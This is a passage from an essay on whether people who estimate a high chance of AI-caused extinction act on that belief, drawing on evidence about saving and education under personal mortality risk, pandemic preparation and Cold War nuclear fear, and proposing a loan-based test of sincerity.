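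Estimates of 50% or more over the next few years are easier to compare with behaviour, because they imply large changes in how people should live. Yudkowsky and Colbourn have made bets consistent with such estimates, and Soares has stopped saving for retirement. But these are only three people, and their choices are well known because they are unusual. Others who give estimates of 70% may not have changed how they live.

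Another possible conclusion is that people's inaction on AI means little, because they rarely act on any large, distant or shared danger. Chow and colleagues collected evidence that people do respond when the danger is their own. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

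A shared danger can also change behavior if people have a cheap way to protect themselves. Some effective altruists and rationalists stocked up on supplies in early 2020, while many of their colleagues and housemates still thought it was absurd to worry about the new coronavirus. Supplies would not protect anyone from extinction, so the same people may do nothing visible about AI even if they fear it more.

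The closest precedent is nuclear war. A few studies found that people who thought nuclear war was more likely during the Cold War saved less, although Chow and colleagues think this research has severe limitations. If the finding is right, a danger can affect what people do with their money even when it is shared, uncertain and beyond anyone's control, so people don't always ignore such dangers. More plausibly, they adapt a little in private but do little to prevent a disaster that one person can hardly influence.

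Some people may also look like hypocrites because they report their independent impression but act on a much lower all-things-considered belief.

The hardest case to excuse is someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction within ten years as their considered belief, yet saves 15% of their income for a distant retirement. By the earlier calculation, they should save about 8% at most. Habit, a generous employer, a less worried spouse or insincerity could explain the difference. One test would be to offer to lend them $100 now for a repayment of $200 in ten years. If savings earn 2% interest, anyone who puts the risk above 39% should accept, though the test needs a lender who trusts them to repay.
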